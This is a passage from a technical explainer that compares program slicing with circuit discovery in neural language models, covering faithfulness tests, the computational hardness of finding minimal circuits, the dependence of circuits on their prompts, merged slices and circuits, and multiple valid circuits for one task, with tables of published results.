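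Two further tests compare the published circuits with random ones. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary collections of edges, but it is less remarkable than the 90% figure suggests. A random circuit of that size is almost certain to lack some of the 1,041 edges in the IOI circuit, and losing a few important ones can make it much less faithful.

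The other comparison measures the damage from removing a circuit from the model. Removing each of the four published circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. However, when activations from corrupted prompts replaced the original ones, removing the IOI or Greater-Than circuit did more damage than removing every edge in the model. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to establish its quality.

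A circuit passes one of the strict tests when the test detects no significant fault in the available data, which does not prove the circuit correct. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real fault.

### How hard it is to find small exact circuits

A better search might find circuits that are both small and exact, where they exist. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation this would take. Their results are for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network in a transformer's MLP layers, and the search keeps or removes single neurons.

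One of their problems gives a network M, an input x and a maximum size u, and asks for a circuit C of at most u neurons for which:

*C(x) = M(x)*

Deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete. As with finding a smaller dynamic slice of a program, no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is still hard for shallow networks. An efficient algorithm also can't always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

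The problem becomes harder still if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Running a proposed circuit once is enough to check it on one input, but even checking it on all inputs is hard, because that requires ruling out any input on which the circuit and the network differ. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of problems that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP.

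No algorithm can find the smallest static slice of every program. An algorithm can do this for the neural networks discussed here, because they have no loops and always finish, but it may take far too long.

Adolfi and colleagues also describe an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. It has to match the network, and it must contain at least one known neuron whose removal breaks the match. A binary search can find one quickly:

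1. Put the components in a list. The full network passes the test, and an empty circuit fails it.
2. Remove the first half of the list and test what remains. If it passes, try removing more. If it fails, try removing fewer.
3. Continue until removing the first k components passes and removing one more fails. Component k + 1 is then the breaking point.

This search would take about 15 tests for a list as long as GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, but the circuit it returns could contain thousands of unnecessary parts. For example, if the first component on the list is essential and nothing can compensate for its removal, every test fails and the search returns the whole network.

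Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem. It runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general. This would help explain why its circuits often contain unnecessary edges, and why a circuit that works on the tested prompts can fail on others.

The proofs only partly explain why slices of a network are approximate. They concern the worst case, and trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. The definitions also require the circuit's output to match exactly, and the paper leaves approximate outputs to future work. Hardness explains why a search may keep more of the network than necessary, but researchers choose to tolerate some error in the output.

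### Circuits with a proven limit on error

ACDC and similar methods measure a circuit's error only on the prompts they run. Hadad and colleagues instead prove a limit on the error that covers a continuous region of inputs. For an image classifier, the requirement is:

*|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in the region*

C(z) and G(z) are the logits that the circuit and the full network give the correct category. The region contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of one of three chosen images by no more than a small fixed amount. The verification software used for replacement values can also prove this requirement for all these images at once.

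Like ACDC, the search tests one component at a time, but it removes a component only if the verifier proves that the error stays within δ. If the verifier runs out of time, the component stays. The search is therefore conservative in the same sense as a static slicer, except that it guarantees a maximum error instead of exact values.

Hadad and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary search that checked only the three images. They used four small networks, which recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The table gives average results:

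| Network | Components | Kept by ordinary search | Kept by proof-based search | Ordinary circuits within δ across the region | Time for proof-based search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

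The ordinary search took less than a second, but most of its circuits exceeded the permitted error somewhere in the region, even though every image there is very similar to one the search had checked. The proof-based circuits stayed within the limit everywhere and had, on average, at most about three more components than the ordinary ones. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of cases in which the verifier timed out while checking an ordinary circuit.

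Hadad and colleagues also studied which searches can guarantee that no group of parts is unnecessary. They use a small network that computes:

*f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x*

ReLU is the rectifier, and each of the three terms is a separate component. The two ReLU terms are like the lines x = x + 1 and x = x - 1 in the discussion of ORBS. For positive x, a search has to remove both together to leave the output unchanged.

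This problem doesn't arise if adding components to a good circuit can never make it a bad one. A single pass of the search then always ends with a circuit that would become bad if any component or group of components were removed. Most measures of faithfulness don't have this property. For instance, adding a negative head to a circuit can move its logit difference away from the full model's.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds under two conditions. First, the circuit must stay within δ for every input in one region and every replacement value from a second region that includes the first. Second, whenever activations from different inputs in the second region are combined, some single input in that region must be able to produce the result. The circle of activations that Grant and colleagues describe breaks the second condition, because combining parts of two normal points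 gave a point outside the circle. Real networks may often break it too.

The guarantee also covers little outside the chosen region. A proof for three photographs of cats and their near copies does not apply to a fourth photograph. Among program slices, a conditioned slice has the closest guarantee.

The largest network in these experiments had 72 components. Hadad and colleagues limited the verifier's main search to 45 seconds per check. At that limit, checking each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges once could take about 17 days, even if the verifier could handle a model that large.

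## Why a circuit depends on the inputs used to find it

A circuit depends on its prompts for much the same reason that a dynamic slice depends on its input. Both record the effects that occurred on particular runs, and other runs may involve other parts of the network or program. When Korel and Laski's method is applied to Weiser's program with X = 0, the slice on TOTAL leaves out the line that multiplies X by Y, because that line never ran. The slice therefore still gives 0 when X is 3 and Y is 4, although the full program gives 12.

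Circuit researchers usually search over hundreds of prompts to avoid relying on a single one. A dynamic slice can also be computed for many inputs, but it has to give the right values on every input, while a circuit usually has to do well only on average across its prompts.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose that removing an edge raises the divergence from the full model by 1.0 on 5% of the prompts and has no effect on the rest:

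*average effect = 0.05 × 1.0 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.05*

With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC removes the edge, whereas ORBS would keep a line that behaved like this. ACDC would still remove the edge with more prompts of the same kind, since the average would stay at 0.05. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would keep the edge, but it would also keep every edge that adds 0.05 on all the prompts.

An average can hide an edge that matters on every prompt. According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, researchers using EAP-IG usually average an edge's scores over the prompts before taking the absolute value. An edge that raises the logit difference by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half therefore scores 0.

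To find out how badly published circuits do on individual prompts, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three tasks. They ran the circuit on all million pairs and measured the KL divergence from the full model:

| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
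| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Even the averages are high, probably because a prompt and its corrupted version could differ in the place and the object as well as the names, so the removed edges carried more misleading information. In the original IOI data, the two prompts differ only in the names.

The worst IOI cases often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit do little in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. The dataset contains only eight objects, so the circuit may do just as badly on untested ones.

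For the documentation task, seven of the ten worst cases shared one corrupted prompt, which had a parameter called `file`. The circuit tended to predict `file` even though the original prompt didn't contain it. The Greater-Than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the full model's even in its ten worst cases.

Sampling can put a limit on how often a circuit fails badly. Suppose a researcher draws 1,049 independent pairs at random and finds that the divergence is at or below some value for 99.5% of them. A formula proved by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso then gives at least a 95% chance that the divergence is also at or below that value for 99% of all possible pairs. The divergence on the remaining 1% could be arbitrarily large. Covering every input in a region requires a proof like those of Hadad and colleagues.

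A terrible score on one prompt doesn't always mean that the circuit failed, however. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures how much a metric changes between the corrupted and original prompts, and compares the change in the circuit with the change in the full model:

*unfaithfulness = |1 − (change in circuit ÷ change in model)|*

If the metric changes by 0.80 in the model and 0.40 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 0.5. If it changes by 0.01 in the model and 0.21 in the circuit, the unfaithfulness is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.20. On one real prompt, the score was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 edges and about 80 for a larger circuit. The paper found that extreme scores usually occurred on prompts where the model's change was close to zero, and it describes this variation as largely harmless. That explanation doesn't apply to the kiss and the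 necklace, because the KL divergence isn't divided by the size of the model's change.

### Merging slices and circuits from several inputs

If an average hides what happens on individual inputs, an obvious remedy is to find a slice for each input and keep every line that appears in any of them. This works for TOTAL, where the two dynamic slices together contain the same statements as the static slice. It doesn't work in general. De Lucia, Harman and colleagues (2003), in *Unions of Slices are not Slices*, give a short counterexample:

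```
1   read(n)
2   x = 1
3   y = 2
4   if (n == 1)
5       y = 1
6   if (y == 2)
7       x = 2
```

The criterion is the final value of x. When n is 1, line 5 changes y to 1, the test on line 6 fails, and x stays at 1. The dynamic slice for this input contains only line 2. When n is 2, line 5 doesn't run, the test on line 6 succeeds, and line 7 sets x to 2. The slice for this input contains lines 3, 6 and 7. Merging the two slices gives this program:

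```
2   x = 1
3   y = 2
6   if (y == 2)
7       x = 2
```

It always sets x to 2, which is wrong when n is 1. In the original program, line 5 prevents line 7 from running when n is 1, but neither slice contains line 5. The slice for n = 1 could omit line 5 because it also omitted line 7, and the slice for n = 2 could omit it because line 5 never ran on that input.

Hall had already noticed the problem and proposed a solution in *Automatic extraction of executable program subsets by simultaneous dynamic program slicing* (1995). His method computes one slice for all the inputs together. In the example, the slice must include line 7 for n = 2, so it must also include the lines that stop line 7 from running when n is 1, which are line 5, the test on line 4 and the line that reads n. The slice is then the whole program, and no smaller slice is correct on both inputs. Hall wanted to extract working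 parts of large systems using representative inputs, and in his experiments the method consistently produced smaller subsets than three alternatives.

Static slices can fail in the same way if they satisfy Weiser's definition but break the original dependences. De Lucia and colleagues use a program that runs x = 2 and x = x + 1, then repeats both lines, so x ends at 3. Two valid slices keep the first x = 2, but one keeps the first x = x + 1 and the other keeps the second. Merging them gives one x = 2 and two additions, so x ends at 4. Static slicers that trace dependences avoid this mistake because they never connect the second addition to the first x = 2.

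Preserving dependences is not enough to make merging dynamic slices safe. De Lucia and colleagues expect merging to be safe when the slices come from the same input and differ only in the variables they were computed for. The unions that Szegedi and colleagues compared with static slices came from many inputs, so they are useful for estimating which statements matter but may not run correctly. Danicic, De Lucia and Harman later worked on building unions that run correctly, in *Building executable union slices using conditioned slicing* (2004).

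Merging circuits carries the same risk. Some researchers now look for a separate circuit for each prompt. *Query Circuits* (2025), for example, does this for single exam questions and sums. To see what could go wrong if someone merged such circuits, take a neuron that outputs s − i when this is positive and 0 otherwise, and suppose removed edges carry zero:

| | s | i | Full neuron | Smallest exact circuit | Merged circuit (s only) |
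|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 1 | 0 | no edges | 1 |
| Prompt B | 1 | 0 | 1 | the edge from s | 1 |

On prompt A, i cancels s, so removing both edges leaves the output at 0. On prompt B, i is already 0, so only the edge from s matters. The merged circuit includes the edge from s but not the edge from i, so it outputs 1 on prompt A instead of 0. The edge from i has the same role as line 5.

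ACDC avoids this kind of merging because, like Hall's method, it uses all its inputs together. But it still decides whether to remove an edge based on the average error. If 5% of the prompts are like A, dropping the edge from i causes an average error of 0.05, so ACDC removes the edge when the threshold is 0.1.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) ran the closest experiment, which merged circuits for different tasks. They trained a transformer with about 58 million parameters to edit strings in ten ways, and found a circuit of individual neurons for each operation. The circuit for reversing a string was up to 96% accurate. When they merged it with the circuit for swapping the first and last characters, accuracy at reversing fell to 45%. The merged circuit contained every neuron of the reversing circuit, so the extra neurons, or the new averages described below, must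 have caused the drop.

Merging circuits can also add an ability. Neither the reversing circuit nor the circuit for repeating a string could perform "echo", which repeats only the last character, but their merged circuit did so with 78% accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is partly modular.

These results are only loosely comparable to merging slices. Everything outside a merged circuit carries average values from one of the two tasks, and those averages may suit the other task badly. Some of the fall from 96% to 45% could come from the averages rather than from the added neurons.

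### Testing a circuit on a new kind of sentence

Researchers found the IOI circuit using sentences that repeat one of two names. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on sentences that repeat both. In one example, John and Mary go to a store, Mary is happy, and John gives a drink to someone the model must name. The right answer is still Mary. According to the usual account, the circuit finds the names, discards any that repeat and outputs the one that is left. Both names repeat here, so no name would be left and the circuit should fail.

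They wrote 200 sentences of each type and compared the logit differences:

| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Mary once, John twice) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice, John twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times, John twice | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The full model did worse on the new sentences, but the circuit was almost always right. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the edges that the circuit leaves out. Some heads detect a repeated name, and others use that signal to make the model less likely to predict it. In the original sentences only John repeats, so the circuit includes the path from John's second mention to the detecting heads, but not the paths from other words.

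In the full model, the repetition of Mary's name in the new sentences also sends a signal to these heads. One of the heads that steer the model away from a name then divides its attention between John and Mary. In the circuit, ablation replaces the signal from Mary with average values, which removes the information that makes the sentence difficult. The head therefore concentrates on John, and the circuit strongly favours Mary. Judged by accuracy alone, the circuit would appear to generalise very well, even though it no longer behaves like the model.

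When Nainani and colleagues searched again with the new sentences, they recovered every component of the original circuit, plus edges from the additional words. The edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% when Mary's name appeared twice and 85% when it appeared three times. This suggests that the model uses the same components for all three types of sentence, and that the original circuit lacked some connections because the original prompts didn't require them. But the new sentences differ only slightly from the old ones.

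### One mechanism, sampled badly

If a search returns different circuits for different inputs, the model may be computing the answer in different ways, or it may be using one mechanism throughout while the search happens to select different parts of it. Bayat Makou and colleagues designed their study of common and rare tokens to distinguish these explanations.

Each prompt contained five random words, a target word and ten more random words, followed by the first five again. The model had to predict the target word next. This rule is the same however common the words are, so any difference between circuits has to come from the words or the search. The study had five conditions: four each used words from one frequency band, and a control drew words in proportion to their frequency. It ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, with new prompts each time, which gave 75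 circuits.

The table compares circuits by edge overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Accuracy is an average over all the circuits for each model.

| Model (parameters) | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
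| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency band had an overlap of 0.385. Using different bands lowered the overlap by only 0.019, so most of the difference between circuits is unrelated to word frequency. On average, a circuit's accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points when it was applied to another condition. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover about 99% of the circuits' performance.

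In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, one difference was larger than the averages. Circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were 72% accurate on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to size, since the circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The gap did not appear in a second task, subject–verb agreement, where accuracy fell by at most two percentage points when circuits were tested on other frequency bands.

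They also copied activations at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But the swap worked best at a late layer, which in two models was the last. By then a model has largely computed its answer, so the swap provides little evidence of how it did so.

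The same tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determined whether the rule was to copy a word from the prompt or to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules, and the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other. The frequency bands showed no such separation, so one mechanism is the better explanation for them.

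Some of the instability may come from how methods score edges. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a variant of EAP-IG called CEAP (conductance-based edge attribution patching). EAP-IG averages the gradient over steps between the two prompts, then multiplies that average by the total change in the edge's value. CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the results.

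Suppose an edge's value goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first step and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, while the gradient is 1 in the first step and 5 in the second. The metric changes by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4, which is CEAP's score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in value by the average gradient and gives 1 × 3 = 3, because it weights both steps equally even though the value changes by only 0.1 in the second.

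The paper compared circuits found from four sets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of about 10,000. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more. Better scoring can therefore make the results more stable, although it still averages over the prompts.

### Mechanisms that change with the sentence

Changing a sentence's structure seems to affect the circuit more than changing how common its words are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written using several templates (sentence patterns with gaps to fill in). For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also differed clearly between templates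 for the IOI and Greater-Than tasks and in a Pythia model.

The paper concludes that averaging over templates blends several circuits into one, and that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task because there is no limit to the number of possible templates. In one case it describes, patching a circuit from one prompt was meant to encourage plural verbs, but it made the model favour singular verbs on another prompt.

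Poor sampling can't easily explain these groups, since separate prompts with the same template gave similar circuits. But low overlap alone doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, as the copying task showed. A stronger test would be to run each group's circuit on the other group's prompts and see whether accuracy drops sharply, as it did for the two rules in the small transformers.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence by examining what the edges carry. Its method, ACC++, traces a circuit from one run of the model, without corrupted prompts. For each head in the circuit, ACC++ looks for the signals from earlier components that make the head attend to a particular word. It removes the most important signals until that attention falls below a threshold.

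In GPT-2 small, the circuits found for IOI sentences with two name orders and 15 wordings split cleanly by whether the correct name came first or second. The wording made little difference. One head that copies the correct name to the output appeared in both groups but received very different signals in each. When the correct name came second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several heads marked Kelly as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responded to that mark. That mark can't identify the correct name when it comes first, and in those sentences the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure.

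On this account, the mechanism changes with the order of the names, even though some components stay the same. An analysis that compared only the lists of heads could miss the change. The descriptions of the signals are less certain than the grouping because a language model wrote and judged them. Franco and colleagues call these descriptions suggestive. Their method explains where heads attend, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to produce a signal.

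Models differ in which changes to the prompt most affect the circuit. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped mainly by the prompt's wording. In a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by sentence template and then by language.

Rewording a prompt sometimes has little effect on the circuit found. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies models that rate text on a scale. When the researchers reworded the instruction for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the new circuit in Qwen2.5-7B overlapped with the old one by 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by only 65% to 70%, so the rewording made no more difference than new examples did.

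Each explanation is therefore right for some changes of input. The evidence favours a single mechanism for common and rare words, and at least partly different ones for different name orders. Sparse networks don't clearly remove the second problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that, in the models Gao and colleagues trained, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the weights became sparser, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The extra overlap may only mean that each component was used for more tasks.

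A conditioned slice comes with an explicit condition on its inputs, such as n being a multiple of 4, and a programmer can check that condition against the code. Researchers have no principled way yet to tell which sentence templates share a circuit, so to apply a circuit to a new kind of sentence, they have to test it on those sentences and compare it with the full model on individual prompts as well as on average.

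## Why different slices or circuits can fit the same behaviour

Two searches on the same inputs can return different slices or circuits. The definition of a slice or circuit mostly specifies the behaviour it has to reproduce, and more than one part of a program or network may reproduce that behaviour.

### Several smallest slices of one program

The program that De Lucia and colleagues used to show the danger of merging slices also shows that the smallest slice may not be unique. Without two lines that don't affect x, it reads:

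```
1   x = 2
2   x = x + 1
3   x = 2
4   x = x + 1
```

The criterion is the final value of x, which is 3. No single line produces 3, but three pairs of lines do: 1 and 2, 1 and 4, and 3 and 4. All three pairs are smallest slices by Weiser's definition, and Weiser pointed out that smallest slices need not be unique.

In the full program, line 3 overwrites the result of lines 1 and 2, so the final value comes entirely from lines 3 and 4. A slicer that traces dependences backward finds those two lines. The slice made of lines 1 and 2 also gives the right value, although neither line contributed to it in the full program.

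The difference matters for debugging. Suppose line 3 should have been x = 5. Lines 1 and 2 reproduce the wrong answer without including the mistake. If a programmer changed line 1 to x = 5, the full program would still give 3.

A slicer that always follows the same procedure returns one slice, but which one depends on the details of that procedure. ORBS keeps a different line of the a + b program when it works through its lines in the opposite direction. When Binkley and colleagues reversed the order in which they sliced four files of bash, one file's slice grew from 677 lines to 708 and another's from 375 to 390, while the other two stayed the same.

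### When either of two edges is enough

Suppose part of a network computes y = max(a, b). On the prompt under study, a and b are both 1, and removing an edge replaces its value with 0. The table compares this with two other ways of combining a and b:

| Edges kept | max(a, b) | (a + b) / 2 | min(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only b | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

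For max(a, b), removing either edge alone does not change y, as with the interchangeable edges in the discussion of ACDC. A method that scores each edge separately removes both, so y falls to 0, while ACDC keeps whichever edge it tests last. ACDC's circuit gives exactly the right output on this prompt, but it does not show that the other edge would have worked too.

Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer in which either of two heads was enough. ACDC kept one of the heads. A gradient-based method that scores each head separately kept neither, and a method that learns masks kept one head and several unnecessary nodes.

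Averaging the gradient over several points, as EAP-IG does, only partly solves the problem. For values of 0 and 1, a network can compute the maximum as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). As a and b rise together from 0 to 1, the slope for each edge is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Each edge scores 0.5, so the method can keep both. But each edge also scores 0.5 when the network computes the average, or when it computes the minimum as ReLU(a + b − 1). The score therefore can't show whether either edge alone is enough, each contributes half, or both are needed.

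The table does distinguish these cases, but it requires a run for every combination of edges.

### Backup heads

In a variation on this example, the backup heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit do little in an ordinary run but take over when someone ablates the main heads, which copy the right name to the output.

In a simple model of a network with a backup head, the main head outputs p = 1, the backup head outputs q = 1 − p, and the final output is y = p + q. In the intact network, q is 0 and y is 1. Setting p to 0 raises q to 1, so y stays at 1. Setting q to 0 changes nothing, but setting both to 0 reduces y to 0.

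These are the same results as for max(a, b), although only the main head contributed to the output of the intact network. A researcher can tell the two situations apart by looking at the values in an ordinary run, where q is 0 but a and b are both 1. They can also hold q at 0 while removing p, as JuntaLearner does when it stops later components from compensating. Cutting only the edge from the main head to the output works too, because the backup head still receives the original value of p, so it stays at 0 and y falls to 0. A search that cuts edges can therefore find a main head that a search over whole heads would miss.

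### How much the testing order matters to ACDC

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how the order in which ACDC processes heads affects its results in GPT-2 small. They kept the prompts, metric and threshold the same, and ACDC still worked from later layers to earlier ones. They varied only the order of the heads within each layer, since the numbering of heads has no meaning.

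On IOI, the circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit. When removed edges carried zeros, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges and had 302 in common. Interchangeable edges probably account for some of this variation. Edges with effects close to the threshold could account for more, because each removal slightly changes the effect of the next one.

### Every circuit in a small network

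In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough to test every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that always gave the right answer.

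This number includes circuits with unnecessary parts, since adding a harmless edge to a working circuit gives another working circuit. The circuits also had to match only the network's answer, not its exact output. Still, Méloux and colleagues report that more than one explanation remained when they selected for simplicity.

They then tried to work out what each circuit computed by describing its neurons as logic gates. Suppose a neuron outputs a + b, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "true", and an AND gate if only 2 does. The other neurons can rule out some of these readings, but each circuit still had an average of 536 consistent readings.

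Another approach is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Researchers then swap those neurons' activations between runs and check that the output changes as it would in the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms for XOR, and both passed this test perfectly, with 159 ways of matching them to neurons.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. If anything, these figures are too low, because the search covered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A network that computes more gates presumably has less spare capacity for alternative circuits.

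A similar problem appeared in a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. The network was too large to search completely, so the search covered only its last few layers, which contained 3,209 working circuits. Each of these, combined with all the earlier layers, is a working circuit for the full network.

### Circuits with few edges in common

Language models contain too many possible circuits to test them all, so Chen and colleagues searched for alternatives to the circuits they found. They required each circuit to do the task with every other edge set to zero, which prevents a corrupted prompt from supplying useful information. They call a circuit that can do this a sheaf. Their method finds a circuit by learning a mask for each edge, then searches again with a penalty for using the same edges.

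For IOI in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues found one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both were correct on every test prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tasks, the overlap between two accurate circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%.

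Removing either of these circuits from the model lowered its accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's edges were still in place. This suggests that the circuits are not two independent routes, as a and b are in the maximum. The shared edges may be essential, or edges outside both circuits may interfere once one circuit is gone. The search also favours circuits whose removal harms the model's performance.

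Twenty searches produced circuits that averaged about 930 edges and had only 11 in common. Twenty random sets of that size would almost certainly share no edges, and the 11 shared edges alone were right over 90% of the time. The circuits therefore seem to share a small core that can be extended in many ways, although Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

They then reduced the 11 edges to three, which still gave the right name 86.7% of the time. The three edges form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the value input of head 10.7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting from 0), and to the output. They searched for circuits without any of these edges and found none for the whole task that was more than 80% accurate. They did find accurate ones when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks.

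Head 10.7 is a surprising choice because Conmy and colleagues list it among the negative heads, which make the full model less likely to give the right name. It may favour the right name here because the chain supplies only the head's value input. Without useful queries and keys, the head probably spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. If each mention of a name then lowers that name's logit by 1, the repeated name loses 2 and the right name loses only 1, so the right name ends up with the higher logit. The published IOI circuit instead detects the repeated name and copies the other one.

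In the full model, removing any one of the three edges left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. The edges form a chain, and removing one breaks it, so the drop after removing a second must involve other paths that use the same edges.

A stricter metric makes the discovered circuits more consistent. Chen and colleagues repeated Edge Pruning on IOI with different random starting points. When the loss measured only the right answer, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 6.4%. When it used the KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 34%. A stricter criterion also makes program slices more consistent, because fewer slices satisfy it.

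Chen and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, models will have many dissimilar circuits for the same task. The proof treats the output as roughly a sum of contributions from the edges. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges from 20. If every total lies between −10 and 10, the totals fall into 2,000 intervals of width 0.01, so at least 93 of the choices must have totals within 0.01 of each other. A real model has far more edges, and a circuit scored on accuracy only has to rank the right name first, without closely matching the model's total.

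### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether choosing the most faithful of several fitting circuits selects the one that behaves most like the model. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits on faithfulness, measured by the KL divergence on 100 prompts, and on how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 new prompts. For Greater-Than, they replaced the second measure with a count of valid answers. They call a pair misranked if the more faithful circuit does worse on the second measure.

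They ran four search methods 30 times each on every task and compared the circuits that each method found. With values from other prompts on the removed edges, the results for four tasks in pretrained language models, including IOI and Greater-Than, were:

| Search method | Pairs misranked |
|---|---|
| A mask-learning method (Edge-SP) | 13.2% |
| EAP | 15.9% |
| ACDC | 20.6% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% |

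The problem doesn't depend on the search methods. Geng and colleagues also made circuits by swapping parts of published circuits for parts outside them. On the same four tasks, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of circuits made this way. When they used zero ablation to measure faithfulness but left the second measure unchanged, faithfulness misranked 53.4% of the pairs on Greater-Than. In those misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher for faithfulness gave valid answers about 26 percentage points less often than the other.

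The two measures can disagree simply because the full model gives two answers nearly equal probabilities. Suppose it gives John 52% and Mary 48%. One circuit gives them 49% and 51%, and another gives them 95% and 5%. The first circuit's KL divergence from the full model is only 0.002, but its top answer is Mary, which is wrong. The second gets the right answer with a divergence of 0.77. Neither circuit is clearly the better account of the full model.

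Many of the reversals were also small. For the automated searches with values from other prompts, the preferred circuits were on average only one or two percentage points worse. Chance differences between the two sets of prompts may explain some of these reversals, but they are less likely to explain the large losses with zeros.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to the replacement values, which give a circuit's components inputs they would not normally receive. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the original values on some of the removed edges. For 96 pairs, they found a set of values that reversed the ranking on new prompts as well. For 60 pairs, restoring the removed inputs to about 5% of the eligible components was enough. The search tried up to 50 sets for each pair, so it had many chances to reverse a close result. The experiment shows that replacement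 values can determine which circuit scores higher, but not that restoring a few original values generally makes the ranking more reliable.

### Sufficient, necessary and actually used

Part of a program or network can have three properties that are easy to confuse:

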